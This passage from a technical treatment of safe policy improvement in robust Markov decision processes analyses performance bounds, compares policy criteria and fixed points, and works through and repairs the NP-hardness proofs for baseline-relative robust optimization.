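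Engelen and colleagues propose an intermediate approach: computing a few stationary policies in advance and selecting among them as evidence comes in. One of their examples is an actuator with an unknown slip level $p$ between 0 and 1. A calibration $c$, chosen from the multiples of 1/8, succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The best single calibration, 1/2, can have a success probability 1/4 lower than the best calibration for the actual $p$. If the operator prepares 0, 1/2 and 1 and identifies the best of the three, the largest shortfall is 1/16.

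### Distance from the true optimum

A safe policy may still be far from the best one. Let $\pi^\star$ be an optimal policy in the true model $P^\star$, and define the performance loss of a policy as

$$\Phi(\pi)=\rho(\pi^\star,P^\star)-\rho(\pi,P^\star).$$

If $\Xi$ contains $P^\star$, Theorem 5 of the 2016 paper says that a solution $\pi_S$ satisfies

$$\Phi(\pi_S)\le\min\left\{\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigl(\|e_{\pi^\star}\|_{1,u^\star_{\pi^\star}}+\|e_{\pi_B}\|_{1,u^\star_{\pi_B}}\Bigr),\ \Phi(\pi_B)\right\}.$$

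As before, $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the rewards. For a deterministic policy $\pi$, $e_\pi(x)=e(x,\pi(x))$ is the error bound for the action that $\pi$ takes in state $x$. The weight $u^\star_\pi(x)$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends in $x$ when the true model governs the transitions:

$$u^\star_\pi(x)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(X_t=x).$$

These weights add up to 1, so the norm $\|e_\pi\|_{1,u^\star_\pi}=\sum_x u^\star_\pi(x)\,e_\pi(x)$ is the average error bound along the path of $\pi$. With $\gamma=0.9$, for example, a starting state that the process never revisits has a weight of 0.1.

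The proof rests on a lemma about how much the return of one policy can change between two models. Fix a policy $\pi$ and a model $\xi\in\Xi$. Let $P^\star_\pi$ and $\xi_\pi$ be the matrices of state-to-state probabilities under $\pi$, and let $v^\star$ and $v_\xi$ be the vectors of state values. Each value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so $v^\star=r_\pi+\gamma P^\star_\pi v^\star$ and $v_\xi=r_\pi+\gamma\xi_\pi v_\xi$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

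$$v^\star-v_\xi=\gamma(P^\star_\pi-\xi_\pi)v_\xi+\gamma P^\star_\pi(v^\star-v_\xi).$$

The first term on the right is the error from using the wrong probabilities for a single step. The second is the discounted gap from the next state onwards. Applying the equation repeatedly to that gap shows that the total gap is the expected discounted sum of single-step errors along the policy's path in the true model.

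Each single-step error is limited. The true model and $\xi$ are both within $e_\pi(x)$ of the estimate, so they are within $2e_\pi(x)$ of each other. No state value exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size. The error at $x$ is therefore at most $2\gamma R_{\max}e_\pi(x)/(1-\gamma)$. Summing over the path brings in the weights $u^\star_\pi$ and another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$:

$$|\rho(\pi,P^\star)-\rho(\pi,\xi)|\le\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\|e_\pi\|_{1,u^\star_\pi}.$$

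To get from the lemma to the theorem, write the loss of $\pi_S$ as the optimal policy's advantage over the baseline minus that of $\pi_S$, both in the true model. The true advantage of $\pi_S$ is at least its worst-case improvement. That in turn is at least the worst-case improvement of $\pi^\star$, because $\pi_S$ maximizes this quantity. Hence

$$\Phi(\pi_S)\le\bigl[\rho(\pi^\star,P^\star)-\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)\bigr]-\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl[\rho(\pi^\star,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr].$$

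Let $\xi'$ be the model that attains the minimum. The right-hand side then equals

$$\bigl[\rho(\pi^\star,P^\star)-\rho(\pi^\star,\xi')\bigr]+\bigl[\rho(\pi_B,\xi')-\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)\bigr].$$

Each bracket compares one policy's returns in two models, so the lemma bounds both brackets. This gives the first term in the theorem. The second term, $\Phi(\pi_B)$, follows from safety, because $\pi_S$ returns at least as much as the baseline and so can't be further from the optimum.

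The bound does not include the errors of $\pi_S$ because the objective already evaluates $\pi_S$ under its worst model, so a poor estimate can't make $\pi_S$ look better than it is. An untried state-action pair adds to the bound only if the optimal policy or the baseline uses it. If the baseline generated the data, its average error is probably small, and most of the bound comes from the errors along the optimal policy's path.

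Simply solving the estimated model gives no such protection. Its optimal policy may head for a pair that looks good only because the estimate is wrong. Petrik and colleagues bound the loss of that policy by

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{x,a}e(x,a),$$

which depends on the largest error anywhere. They describe this as a weaker guarantee than Theorem 5, but that is not always so. If every pair has the same error bound $e$, the expression contains $e$ once, while the first term of Theorem 5 contains it twice. Theorem 5 has the smaller first term only when the two path averages add up to less than the largest error. The other advantage of $\pi_S$ is safety, which holds in either case.

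These bounds are loose in absolute terms. For the 36-state grid with $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=5$, the factor in front is 900. No loss there can exceed 100, so the first term improves on that limit only if the two average errors add up to less than 1/9. If they are equal, each must be below about 0.056, which takes about 21,000 samples of every pair the two policies use. No one can compute the bound from data either, because $\pi^\star$ and the weights depend on the true model. The theorem is more useful for showing which errors matter than for certifying a particular policy.

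Petrik and colleagues also show that the bound is tight, using a single decision between two actions. The baseline takes the first action, which returns 1 in the true model and $1+\varepsilon$ in another model. The second action returns $1+2\varepsilon$ in the true model and $1+\varepsilon$ in the other. It improves on the baseline by $2\varepsilon$ in the true model but by 0 in the other, so its worst-case improvement is 0, the same as the baseline's. A solver may therefore choose the baseline, at a loss of $2\varepsilon$ in the true model. Making the second action slightly worse in the other model breaks the tie and leaves the baseline as the only solution.

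The accept-or-reject procedure and the reward-penalty method share this bound because the last step of the proof bounds the two brackets separately, ignoring that their errors can cancel. The inequality before that step does distinguish the methods. In the earlier example with payoffs of ±10, it gives a loss of $1-1=0$ for $\pi_S$, while the accept-or-reject procedure loses 1. The loss of $\pi_S$ is limited by uncertainty about the optimal policy's advantage, which can be much smaller than uncertainty about that policy's return.

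### Three ways to judge a policy

So far the baseline has been the standard of comparison. Other standards lead to other policies, even with the same uncertainty set. Suppose there are two possible models and one decision, whether to keep the baseline or switch to A, C or E.

| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Worst-case return | Largest regret against the best policy | Worst-case improvement over the baseline |
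|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 6 | **6** | 12 | −10 |
| C | 18 | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** |
| E | 15 | 4 | 4 | **3** | −1 |

Each criterion selects a different policy. The best return is 18 in model 1 and 6 in model 2, so E has regret 3 in the first and 2 in the second. Only C is certain to be safe, because in model 1 policy A returns 10 less than the baseline and E returns 1 less.

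If we allow random choices between policies, A and C remain the best by their own criteria. Choosing E with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2 lowers the maximum regret against the best policy from 3 to 2.4. This mixture returns 15.6 in model 1, still less than the baseline.

If the model were known, the three criteria would agree. Each subtracts some number from a policy's return (zero, the best policy's return or the baseline's return), and subtracting the same number from every policy doesn't change their order. With several models, the number differs from one model to the next, which changes which model is the worst for a given policy. All three criteria have the form

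$$\max_\pi\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)+\psi(\xi)\bigr),$$

where $\psi$ assigns a number to each model. In the example, $\psi$ is $(0,0)$ for worst-case return, $(-18,-6)$ for regret against the best policy and $(-16,0)$ for improvement over the baseline.

Maximizing worst-case return suits someone who needs a minimum income whatever happens. A firm that goes bankrupt if it earns less than 5 should choose A. But as Engelen and colleagues point out, a low worst-case return may only mean that some model is hard for every policy.

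If a policy's maximum regret against the best policy for each model is $\delta$, no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$ in any model. Someone about to choose E would therefore gain at most 3 by learning the true model first. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the criterion of minimizing this maximum regret to uncertain rewards, and credits it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. The criterion needs no existing policy, so it also suits a new organisation.

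Maximizing improvement over the baseline suits an organisation that already has a rule and must not do worse. Researchers use the same comparison when the baseline is a human expert and the unknown is the reward function. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) offers two objectives, one based on return and one on the margin over the demonstrator. It maximizes the average over the worst fraction of the possible reward functions, which is less strict than considering only the worst one. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), describes how the margin objective leads the learned policy to imitate the demonstrator where the rewards are very uncertain and to depart from the demonstration where it is clear which states are good or bad.

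Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022) argue in *ARMOR* that it makes no sense to ask which criterion is better in general, because each is optimal by definition for the guarantee it expresses. That seems right mathematically, but an organisation still has to decide which guarantee it wants, and the decision can matter a great deal. In the example, if model 1 is true, A returns 6 and C returns 18.

### Using the solution as a new baseline

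Xie and colleagues prove that optimizing the 2016 objective again, with the new policy as the baseline, does not improve the policy further if the uncertainty set stays the same. They call a policy a fixed point if it solves the problem in which it is the baseline or, equivalently, if no policy has a positive worst-case improvement over it.

Their lemma covers all the criteria above at once. Take any subset $\mathcal{M}$ of the uncertainty set and any function $\psi$ that assigns a number to each model in $\mathcal{M}$. Suppose $\pi$ maximizes

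$$\min_{\xi\in\mathcal{M}}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)+\psi(\xi)\bigr).$$

Then $\pi$ is a fixed point.

The proof is by contradiction. If $\pi$ is not a fixed point, some policy $\pi'$ beats it by at least some $\zeta>0$ in every model in $\Xi$, and therefore in every model in $\mathcal{M}$. Adding $\psi(\xi)$ to both returns doesn't change the difference, so

$$\min_{\xi\in\mathcal{M}}\bigl(\rho(\pi',\xi)+\psi(\xi)\bigr)\ge\min_{\xi\in\mathcal{M}}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)+\psi(\xi)\bigr)+\zeta.$$

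But $\pi$ was supposed to maximize this minimum, which is a contradiction.

With $\mathcal{M}=\Xi$ and $\psi(\xi)=-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)$, the lemma implies that a solution of the 2016 problem is a fixed point. In the four-policy example, C improves on the baseline by 2 in both models. Once C is the new baseline, E is worse by 3 in model 1 and A is worse by 12, so nothing improves on C. The same lemma shows that A and E can't be improved either, so the original baseline is the only one of the four that can.

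Both searches must allow the same policies. In the mixing example, a search over deterministic policies may return the baseline, and a later search over randomized policies would then improve on it by 1/2.

It follows that the optimal policy of any single model in the set is a fixed point. This is the case where $\mathcal{M}$ contains one model and $\psi$ is zero. It is also true directly, because no policy does better in that model, so no policy can do better in every model.

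The model can be as optimistic as the data allow. A fifth policy in the example could be a gamble that returns 20 in model 1, where it is optimal, and −50 in model 2. If an organisation already uses this gamble, switching to C would gain 52 in model 2 but lose 2 in model 1, so the 2016 objective keeps the gamble. The guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline offers little protection when the baseline is reckless.

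The estimated model $\hat P$ also belongs to the uncertainty set, so its optimal policy is a fixed point. An organisation that optimizes against its estimated model therefore can't then use the 2016 objective with the same data to improve the result. New data may help by shrinking the set. If the new data rule out model 1, A improves on C by 4, and C is no longer a fixed point.

The converse of the lemma also holds. Any fixed point $\pi$ maximizes the minimum above for some $\psi$, since one can take $\mathcal{M}=\Xi$ and $\psi(\xi)=-\rho(\pi,\xi)$. So many policies can't be improved, and the baseline determines which of them the method finds. Xie and colleagues conclude that the baseline defines the goal of learning and is more than a setting to tune.

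The baseline does not have to be the behavior policy. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mention robots whose recorded data come from tasks other than the one they must now perform. Improving on the behavior policy would mean little in that case, because that policy was never meant for the new task.

A row of five cells illustrates the point. The process starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. All the data come from a policy that always moves left, so nothing is known about the right side. Suppose the baseline always moves right. The true model is consistent with the data, and in it moving left gives a total reward 0.9 lower than the baseline's (ignoring discounting). Copying the baseline gives zero regret in every model, so the method moves right and gets a reward of 1. Maximizing the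 worst-case return would mean moving left, because the data don't rule out a reward of 0 at the right end.

If the baseline is the behavior policy, the learned policy also moves left, because moving right would lose 0.1 in a model where the right end gives no reward. Both baselines are fixed points, since each is optimal in some model that fits the data. When the user supplies no baseline, Bhardwaj and colleagues train a policy to imitate the data and use it as the baseline. In this example, the resulting policy gets only 0.1.

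## The 2016 proof of NP-hardness, step by step

In Theorem 6 of their 2016 paper, Petrik and colleagues state that two problems are NP-hard. The evaluation problem is to compute a given policy's worst-case improvement over the baseline. The synthesis problem is to find the policy whose worst-case improvement is largest. They first prove that evaluation is hard by a reduction from SAT, then extend the construction to synthesis.

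### Nature's problem with one policy and with two

Suppose first that we only want the lowest return of a single policy $\pi$. Nature then faces an ordinary MDP with the same states as the original process, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP. Nature's action in state $x$ is a choice of the transition probabilities $\xi(\cdot|x,a)$ out of $x$, and its reward is the negative of the policy's expected reward there. The next state follows the distribution $\sum_a\pi(a|x)\,\xi(\cdot|x,a)$. A deterministic policy for nature fixes one such choice in every state, which specifies a model, so finding the worst model is the same as finding nature's best deterministic policy. Policy iteration does this efficiently. In each state, nature can take the choice that gives $\pi$ the lowest return from there on, regardless of how likely the process is to reach that state.

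This no longer works for the difference $\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)$. Each policy defines a separate MDP for nature, but nature has to make the same choices in both. In a state that both policies visit, the choice that lowers the new policy's return may also lower the baseline's. Which effect is larger depends on how often each policy visits that state, and that depends on nature's choices in other states.

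Finding one policy that does well across several MDPs is itself a hard problem. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that deciding whether any policy reaches a given average reward across a collection of MDPs is NP-complete, even if every MDP lasts only three steps. Approximating the best average to within a factor of $7/8+\varepsilon$ is NP-hard for every $\varepsilon>0$. The 2016 proof uses only two MDPs.

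### Encoding a formula in nature's choices

The running example is the formula from the background section:

$$(a\lor b\lor\lnot c)\land(\lnot a\lor d\lor b).$$

A literal is a variable or its negation. The symbol $l_{ij}$ denotes the $j$-th literal of clause $i$, so $l_{11}$ is $a$, $l_{13}$ is $\lnot c$ and $l_{21}$ is $\lnot a$. The formula has four variables and six literal occurrences.

The construction has one state for each variable, where nature chooses T or F. It also has two states for each literal occurrence, $l_{ij}^T$ and $l_{ij}^F$, where nature chooses a bit, 0 or 1. The bits at $l_{ij}^T$ and $l_{ij}^F$ should be (1,0) if the variable is true and (0,1) if it is false, whether or not the literal negates the variable.

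So each occurrence of a variable has its own copy of the variable's value, and nature doesn't have to keep the copies consistent. It can make $a$ true in the first clause and false in the second, or choose a pair such as (1,1) that corresponds to no truth value.

In the example, nature has $4+2\cdot6=16$ binary choices, which give $2^{16}=65{,}536$ deterministic models. A formula with $n$ variables and $L$ variable occurrences gives $n+2L$ choices, so the construction grows in proportion to the formula, while the number of models grows exponentially.

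### The clause scan and the consistency check

Two processes run on these states. Each gives a single reward at the end of a run, and the paper sets $\gamma=1$ to keep the numbers simple.

The new policy produces the clause scan, $\mathcal{M}_1$. It starts at $l_{11}^T$ and goes through the literals of the first clause in order. A positive literal passes if its pair is (1,0), and a negated one passes if its pair is (0,1). The process jumps to the next clause when a literal passes and moves to the next literal of the same clause when one fails. The run ends with reward 0 if all the literals in some clause fail, and with reward −1 if every clause has a passing literal.

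The baseline policy produces the consistency check, $\mathcal{M}_2$. It starts at the variable $a$. If nature chose T there, the process visits the T state of every copy of $a$, and if nature chose F, it visits the F states instead. A bit of 1 lets the run continue, while a bit of 0 ends it with reward 0. After the last copy of $a$ comes the next variable. A run that gets through all the variables ends with +1. (The paper's drawing checks only $a$ and $b$, because $c$ and $d$ occur once each and have no second copy to disagree with. Checking all four makes the proof simpler, so the version here does that.)

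Each occurrence has two states so that the process can make this check. A run's next state can depend only on its current state and on nature's choice there. If each occurrence had a single state, runs with $a$ true and runs with $a$ false would both pass through it. The process would then have no record of the value nature chose for $a$, so it couldn't treat a bit of 1 as agreement in one case and as a contradiction in the other.

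Now take the assignment in which $a$, $b$ and $c$ are true and $d$ is false, and let nature copy it faithfully.

| Occurrence | Literal | Variable's value | Bits at $(l^T, l^F)$ | Passes the scan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_{11}$ | $a$ | true | (1,0) | yes |
| $l_{12}$ | $b$ | true | (1,0) | yes |
| $l_{13}$ | $\lnot c$ | true | (1,0) | no |
| $l_{21}$ | $\lnot a$ | true | (1,0) | no |
| $l_{22}$ | $d$ | false | (0,1) | no |
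| $l_{23}$ | $b$ | true | (1,0) | yes |

The run starts at $l_{11}^T$, where the bit is 1, and moves to $l_{11}^F$, where it is 0. The literal $a$ therefore passes, and the run jumps to the second clause. At $l_{21}^T$ the bit is 1, but $\lnot a$ needs a 0, so the run moves to $l_{22}^T$. The bit there is 0, but $d$ needs a 1, so the run moves to the last literal, $b$. Since $b$ passes with the pair (1,0), the run ends with −1.

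In the check, $a$ is T, with a 1 at both $l_{11}^T$ and $l_{21}^T$. Then $b$ is T, with a 1 at both $l_{12}^T$ and $l_{23}^T$, $c$ is T, with a 1 at $l_{13}^T$, and $d$ is F, with a 1 at $l_{22}^F$. The run ends with +1. The new policy's return minus the baseline's is $-1-1=-2$.

Suppose nature instead changes the second copy of $a$, at $l_{21}$, to (0,1). The first clause still passes because $a$ is true there, and the second now passes at once because $a$ is false there. The scan still ends with −1. But the check fails for either value of $a$, since it reaches the 0 at $l_{21}^T$ if $a$ is T and the 0 at $l_{11}^F$ if $a$ is F. The baseline returns 0, and the difference is only −1.

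### Why −2 means satisfiable

The claim is that the smallest difference over all models is −2 if the formula is satisfiable, and greater than −2 otherwise. The difference cannot be below −2, because the scan yields at least −1 and the check yields at most +1.

One direction of the proof generalizes the trace above. Given a satisfying assignment, nature copies it into every pair of bits. Each clause contains a true literal, and that literal's pair makes the clause pass, so the scan ends with −1. All copies agree, so the check ends with +1.

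For the converse, we must first handle models in which nature randomizes, for example by choosing the bit 1 with probability 0.3. Petrik and colleagues do this with a brief remark about discounting, but there is a simpler argument. No run of either process visits the same state twice, so if we hold nature's other choices fixed, each return is a linear function of the probability at any one state. The difference between the returns is therefore linear too, and a linear function on the interval from 0 to 1 has its minimum at an endpoint. We can replace the probabilities by 0 or 1, one state at a time, without ever increasing the difference. Engelen and colleagues prove a general version for rectangular sets, which applies whenever no uncertain choice shared by the two policies lies on a cycle.

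Suppose a deterministic model achieves −2. Then the scan ends with −1 and the check with +1. Give each variable the truth value that nature chose in the variable's own state. The scan found a literal that passes in every clause. If that literal is positive, its pair is (1,0). If nature had set the variable to F, the check would have visited the F state of this copy, found the 0 there and failed. So the variable is true, and so is the literal. If the literal is negated, its pair is (0,1), and the same reasoning with T and F exchanged shows that the variable is false and the literal true. Every clause contains a true literal, so the assignment satisfies the formula.

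For an unsatisfiable formula, the minimum is −1, because nature can always copy some assignment consistently and get the +1 from the check. An approximate answer to the evaluation problem would therefore be enough to decide satisfiability, as long as its error was always below 1/2.

### From evaluation to synthesis

Finding the best policy could be easy even if evaluating some policies is hard, because the best policy might always be one that is easy to evaluate. A solver could then ignore the others. The second half of the proof rules this out by making a hard-to-evaluate policy the best one.

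Petrik and colleagues merge the two processes into one with two actions in every state. The scan action follows the transitions and rewards of $\mathcal{M}_1$. The check action follows those of $\mathcal{M}_2$, but subtracts 3 from the reward each time. The final rewards stay the same. The baseline policy always takes the check action, and the candidate policy always takes the scan action. The penalty is meant to discourage a new policy from taking the baseline's actions. Ending with +1 instead of −1 is a gain of 2, which is less than the penalty of 3.

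Let $k$ be the number of variables plus the number of literal occurrences. This is the length of a complete consistency check, 10 in the example. The baseline pays 3 in each of these states, so it returns $-3k+1$ if the check succeeds. When the formula is satisfiable, nature can bring the improvement of the scan policy down to

$$-1-(-3k+1)=3k-2,$$

or 28 in the example. The proof asserts that the optimal worst-case improvement equals $3k-2$ if the formula is satisfiable and exceeds it otherwise. An algorithm for the synthesis problem would then decide SAT.

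### Charges that depend on the length of the run

This last step does not work as printed. The checks from here on come from working through the construction by hand, except where a published paper is named.

Some of the problems are only notational errors. In the proof that a satisfying assignment gives −2, the paper lists the new policy's return as 1 and the baseline's as −1, which would make the difference +2. In the converse, it assigns both values to the baseline. The construction itself has the correct signs. The paper also puts the return of the charged baseline between $3k$ and $3k+1$, but the bounds should be $-3k$ and $-3k+1$. The threshold $3k-2$ is consistent with the corrected signs.

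The two processes also start in different states, the scan at $l_{11}^T$ and the check at $a$, but the objective compares two policies from the same start. Both can start at $a$ if the scan action leads from there to $l_{11}^T$ with certainty.

The charge causes a more serious problem because the number of charges depends on how long the run lasts. The proof counts $k$ charges on every run of the baseline, but the check stops at the first 0, and the baseline incurs no charges after that. A high baseline return favors nature, so nature now benefits from making the check fail as early as possible.

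Suppose nature gives every clause a passing literal, whether or not these literals are consistent, and then sets $a$ to the value that its first copy contradicts. The scan ends with −1. The baseline receives −3 at $a$ and −3 at the first copy, then stops with a return of −6. The improvement is $-1+6=5$, far below 28. Nature can do this for every formula with at least two literals, satisfiable or not, so we can't tell whether a formula is satisfiable by comparing the scan policy's worst case with $3k-2$.

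Padding all runs of the baseline to the same length repairs this. The order of the check is fixed, so a run that fails in the $m$-th state has $k-m$ states left. Instead of stopping, it passes through $k-m$ extra states that each charge 3 and do nothing else. A single chain of $k-2$ extra states is enough, since a run can enter it at whichever point leaves the right number of steps. The baseline now pays exactly $3k$ in every model, and nature's options in the example become:

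| Nature's choices | Scan policy's return | Baseline's return | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent copies of a satisfying assignment | −1 | −29 | 28 |
| Consistent copies of any other assignment | 0 | −29 | 29 |
| Inconsistent copies, every clause passes | −1 | −30 | 29 |
| Inconsistent copies, some clause fails | 0 | −30 | 30 |

The first row is available only if the formula is satisfiable, so the scan policy guarantees 28 for satisfiable formulas and 29 for all others.

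We still have to show that no other policy guarantees more than 28 when the formula is satisfiable. Suppose nature chooses the model built from a satisfying assignment. A run that takes only scan actions returns −1. A run that takes the check action at least once loses at least 3 and gains at most 1 at the end, so it returns at most −2. (The paper gives a bound of −3, which overlooks the possible final reward.) Every policy produces some mixture of these runs, so its return in this model is at most −1, while the baseline's is −29. Its worst-case improvement is therefore at most 28, and the proof works with the threshold $3k-2$ when padding is used.

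The repair also works with a discount factor below 1, but the runs of the scan then need padding too, because a reward of −1 counts for less the later it comes. If every run of the scan policy and of the baseline has length $H$, multiplying all final rewards and charges by $\gamma^{-H}$ compensates for the discounting, and the threshold changes by a known amount. Engelen and colleagues pad the paths in their construction for the same reason.

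### Finding the guarantee and finding the policy

Even after this repair, the reduction shows only that computing the optimal worst-case improvement is hard. It doesn't rule out a fast method that outputs an optimal policy without its guarantee. In the padded construction, taking the scan action everywhere is optimal for every formula, and only its guarantee changes, from 28 to 29. Such a method could therefore give the same answer on all these instances.

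This matters because an organisation mainly needs the policy, not the size of its guarantee.

Adding a third action to the starting state closes the gap. This action ends the process immediately with a reward of −1/2. The baseline's return is at most −29, so the action guarantees an improvement of 28.5, which lies between the two possible guarantees of the scan policy.

If the formula is satisfiable, every optimal policy always takes the new option. In the model built from a satisfying assignment, runs that skip it return at most −1, so a policy that gives them any probability guarantees less than 28.5. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no optimal policy ever takes the new option. Under any consistent assignment, the baseline returns −29 and runs that skip the new option return at most 0. A policy that takes the new option with probability $p$ therefore guarantees at most $29-p/2$, whereas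 the scan policy guarantees 29. The first action of an optimal policy thus shows whether the formula is satisfiable, so finding such a policy is also NP-hard.

### One choice for two actions

All the arguments above, for both evaluation and synthesis, assume that nature's bit in a state applies to both actions there. For instance, at $l_{11}^T$, a bit of 1 sends the scan action to $l_{11}^F$ and the check action to $l_{21}^T$. The uncertainty is therefore coupled, because one choice governs two state-action pairs.

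However, the 2016 paper uses rectangular uncertainty sets and states that these do not guarantee tractability for this objective. Its theorem is therefore about rectangular sets, even though the proof needs coupled ones.

This mismatch invalidates the reduction, as the smallest unsatisfiable formula, $a\land\lnot a$, shows. The formula has two clauses with one literal each. The scan ends with −1 only if the first copy of $a$ is (1,0) and the second is (0,1). With a single bit per state, the check must then fail, so the minimum difference is −1, as it should be for an unsatisfiable formula. Now let nature choose separately for the two actions.

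| State | Nature's choice for the scan action | Nature's choice for the check action |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (no choice) | T |
| $l_{11}^T$ | 1 | 1 |
| $l_{11}^F$ | 0 | (not visited) |
| $l_{21}^T$ | **0** | **1** |
| $l_{21}^F$ | 1 | (not visited) |

The scan ends with −1 and the check ends with +1, giving a difference of −2 even though the formula is unsatisfiable. The two columns conflict only at $l_{21}^T$, so decoupling the actions in that one state is enough to invalidate the proof.

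For every formula, nature can make the first literal of each clause pass for the scan action and copy any assignment consistently for the check action, which together give −2. Padding doesn't help, because nature then always reaches $3k-2$. The result of Engelen and colleagues on policies that share no uncertain state-action pair applies here, since the scan policy and the baseline take different actions in every state.

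This construction would still fail if both policies took the same action. They would then move to the same next state whenever nature chose the same bit, but the scan and the check have to continue from different states.

A smaller mismatch is in the shape of the sets. The proof gives nature two possible next states and treats them as the extreme points of an L1 set. But an L1 set that lets nature choose either state with certainty must have a radius of at least 1. If the estimate is split evenly between the two states and the radius is exactly 1, nature can also move up to half of the probability to any third state, including one that should be unreachable from there in the construction. We can reasonably exclude such transitions if we know how the process works, but the resulting set no longer fits the paper's definition.

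With the repairs above, the argument proves NP-hardness for s-rectangular sets, where one choice by nature in a state can affect every action there. The result is still informative because ordinary robust MDPs remain tractable under this coupling. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), one can compute, for such sets, a policy whose worst-case return is within any $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the number of digits of accuracy. So the difficulty in the repaired proof comes from combining the coupling with a comparison between two policies.

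This kind of coupling also occurs in practice. In the battery-trading problem that Petrik and colleagues use as a test, energy price movements are uncertain but don't depend on what the operator buys or sells. For a given current price, one unknown distribution of the next price therefore affects every available action at every battery level that can occur with that current price.

Engelen and colleagues say in a footnote that the 2016 paper proved its result only under a restrictive constraint on the policies. They may mean the requirement that the same policy of nature be used in both MDPs, but the footnote doesn't elaborate. In a proof for rectangular sets, the two policies have to take the same action wherever the uncertainty matters and still end up in different places afterwards. The 2026 construction by Engelen and colleagues works this way.

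## Whether the problem stays hard when uncertainties are independent

In the 2016 proof, the uncertainty is coupled because one bit chosen by nature controls two different actions. Engelen and colleagues keep the plan of that proof but remove the coupling. They allow only one action in each state with an uncertain transition, so the policy and the baseline both take it. The two choose different actions one step later, in states where nothing is uncertain. This lets them prove that evaluating a policy against a fixed baseline is coNP-hard even when the uncertainty is rectangular.

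### One action wherever something is uncertain

In the 2016 construction, the state $l_{11}^T$ had both a scan action and a check action. In the 2026 construction, it has a single action, and the bit determines which of two outcome states comes next, one for 0 and one for 1. Each outcome state then has a scan action and a check action, with no uncertainty in their transitions.

The uncertain transition now belongs to a single state-action pair, which both policies use, so nature makes only one choice there. The uncertainty set is rectangular because no constraint links that pair to any other.

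Nature can no longer satisfy both policies' tests on the formula $a\land\lnot a$, which broke the 2016 reduction under rectangular uncertainty. Both clauses pass only if the first copy of $a$ is (1,0) and the second is (0,1). Previously, nature could choose 0 for the scan action at $l_{21}^T$ and 1 for the check action. Now both policies arrive at the outcome state for 0, where the check fails if $a$ is T. If $a$ is F, the check fails at $l_{11}^F$.

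### The gap between 2 and 2 − 1/n

The clause policy scans the formula as before and accepts if every clause has a passing literal. The consistency policy differs slightly from the 2016 check. The process first draws one of the $n$ variables uniformly at random. Nature's choice in that variable's state commits the policy to T or F, and the policy then checks only the copies of that variable, accepting if they all agree with the committed value. Its probability of accepting is therefore the fraction of variables whose copies are consistent.

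Acceptance is worth +1 to the clause policy and −1 to the consistency policy, and rejection is worth 0 to both. The clause policy's return minus the consistency policy's is then the sum of their acceptance probabilities. If the clause policy is the baseline and the consistency policy is the new one, this sum is the baseline regret, which nature wants to make as large as possible. (Exchanging the signs of the two payoffs exchanges the roles and gives the 2016 arrangement.)

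As in the padded version of the 2016 proof, extra states make every run take exactly $H$ steps, and the accepting payoffs are $\gamma^{-H}$ and $-\gamma^{-H}$, which discounting turns into exactly 1 and −1. The number of digits needed to write these payoffs is proportional to $H$, so the reduction still runs in polynomial time.

In the running example, $(a\lor b\lor\lnot c)\land(\lnot a\lor d\lor b)$, nature can copy a satisfying assignment. The clause policy then accepts and all four audits pass, so the regret is 2. If nature changes the second copy of $a$ from (1,0) to (0,1), the clause policy still accepts, but the audit of $a$ fails while the other three pass, so the regret falls to $1+3/4=1.75$.

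In general, the regret reaches 2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For an unsatisfiable formula, nature has two options. It can let some clause fail, which leaves at most 1 from the audits. Or it can make every clause pass, in which case at least one variable has inconsistent copies, and the regret is at most

$$1+\frac{n-1}{n}=2-\frac1n.$$

The worst-case baseline regret is therefore at most $2-\frac{1}{2n}$ exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the evaluation problem is coNP-hard.

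Auditing a single variable gives a gap of $1/n$, which is smaller than the gap of 1 in the 2016 proof, where the check goes through all the variables in turn. However, the single-variable audit visits the copies in clause order, as the scan does, so the process has no loops, however a policy mixes scan and check actions. A check of all the variables has to jump back to the first clause for each new variable, so a policy that mixes the two kinds of action could loop. Neither of the two policies loops on its own, so the version that checks all the variables also proves hardness for rectangular sets, and it keeps the gap of 1 and the tolerance for errors below 1/2.

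### Why the worst model is usually a corner

The argument above covered only models in which nature picks 0 or 1 for certain. As the previous section showed, probabilities in between don't help nature, because each run passes through an uncertain pair at most once, which makes the difference in returns linear in that pair's probabilities. Engelen and colleagues need this condition only for the pairs that both policies use. If none of those pairs lies on a loop of either policy, some corner of the rectangular set is a worst model.

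If only one policy uses a state-action pair, some corner is still optimal for nature at that pair, even with loops. With nature's choices everywhere else fixed, the other policy's return is constant, and the first policy's return is a ratio of two linear functions of nature's choice at the pair. Along any straight line, such a ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant, so no point is better for nature than the best corner.

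If a state-action pair has two possible next states and the estimated probability of one is 0.6, an L1 bound of 0.2 allows that probability to range from 0.5 to 0.7. The corners are at 0.5 and 0.7.

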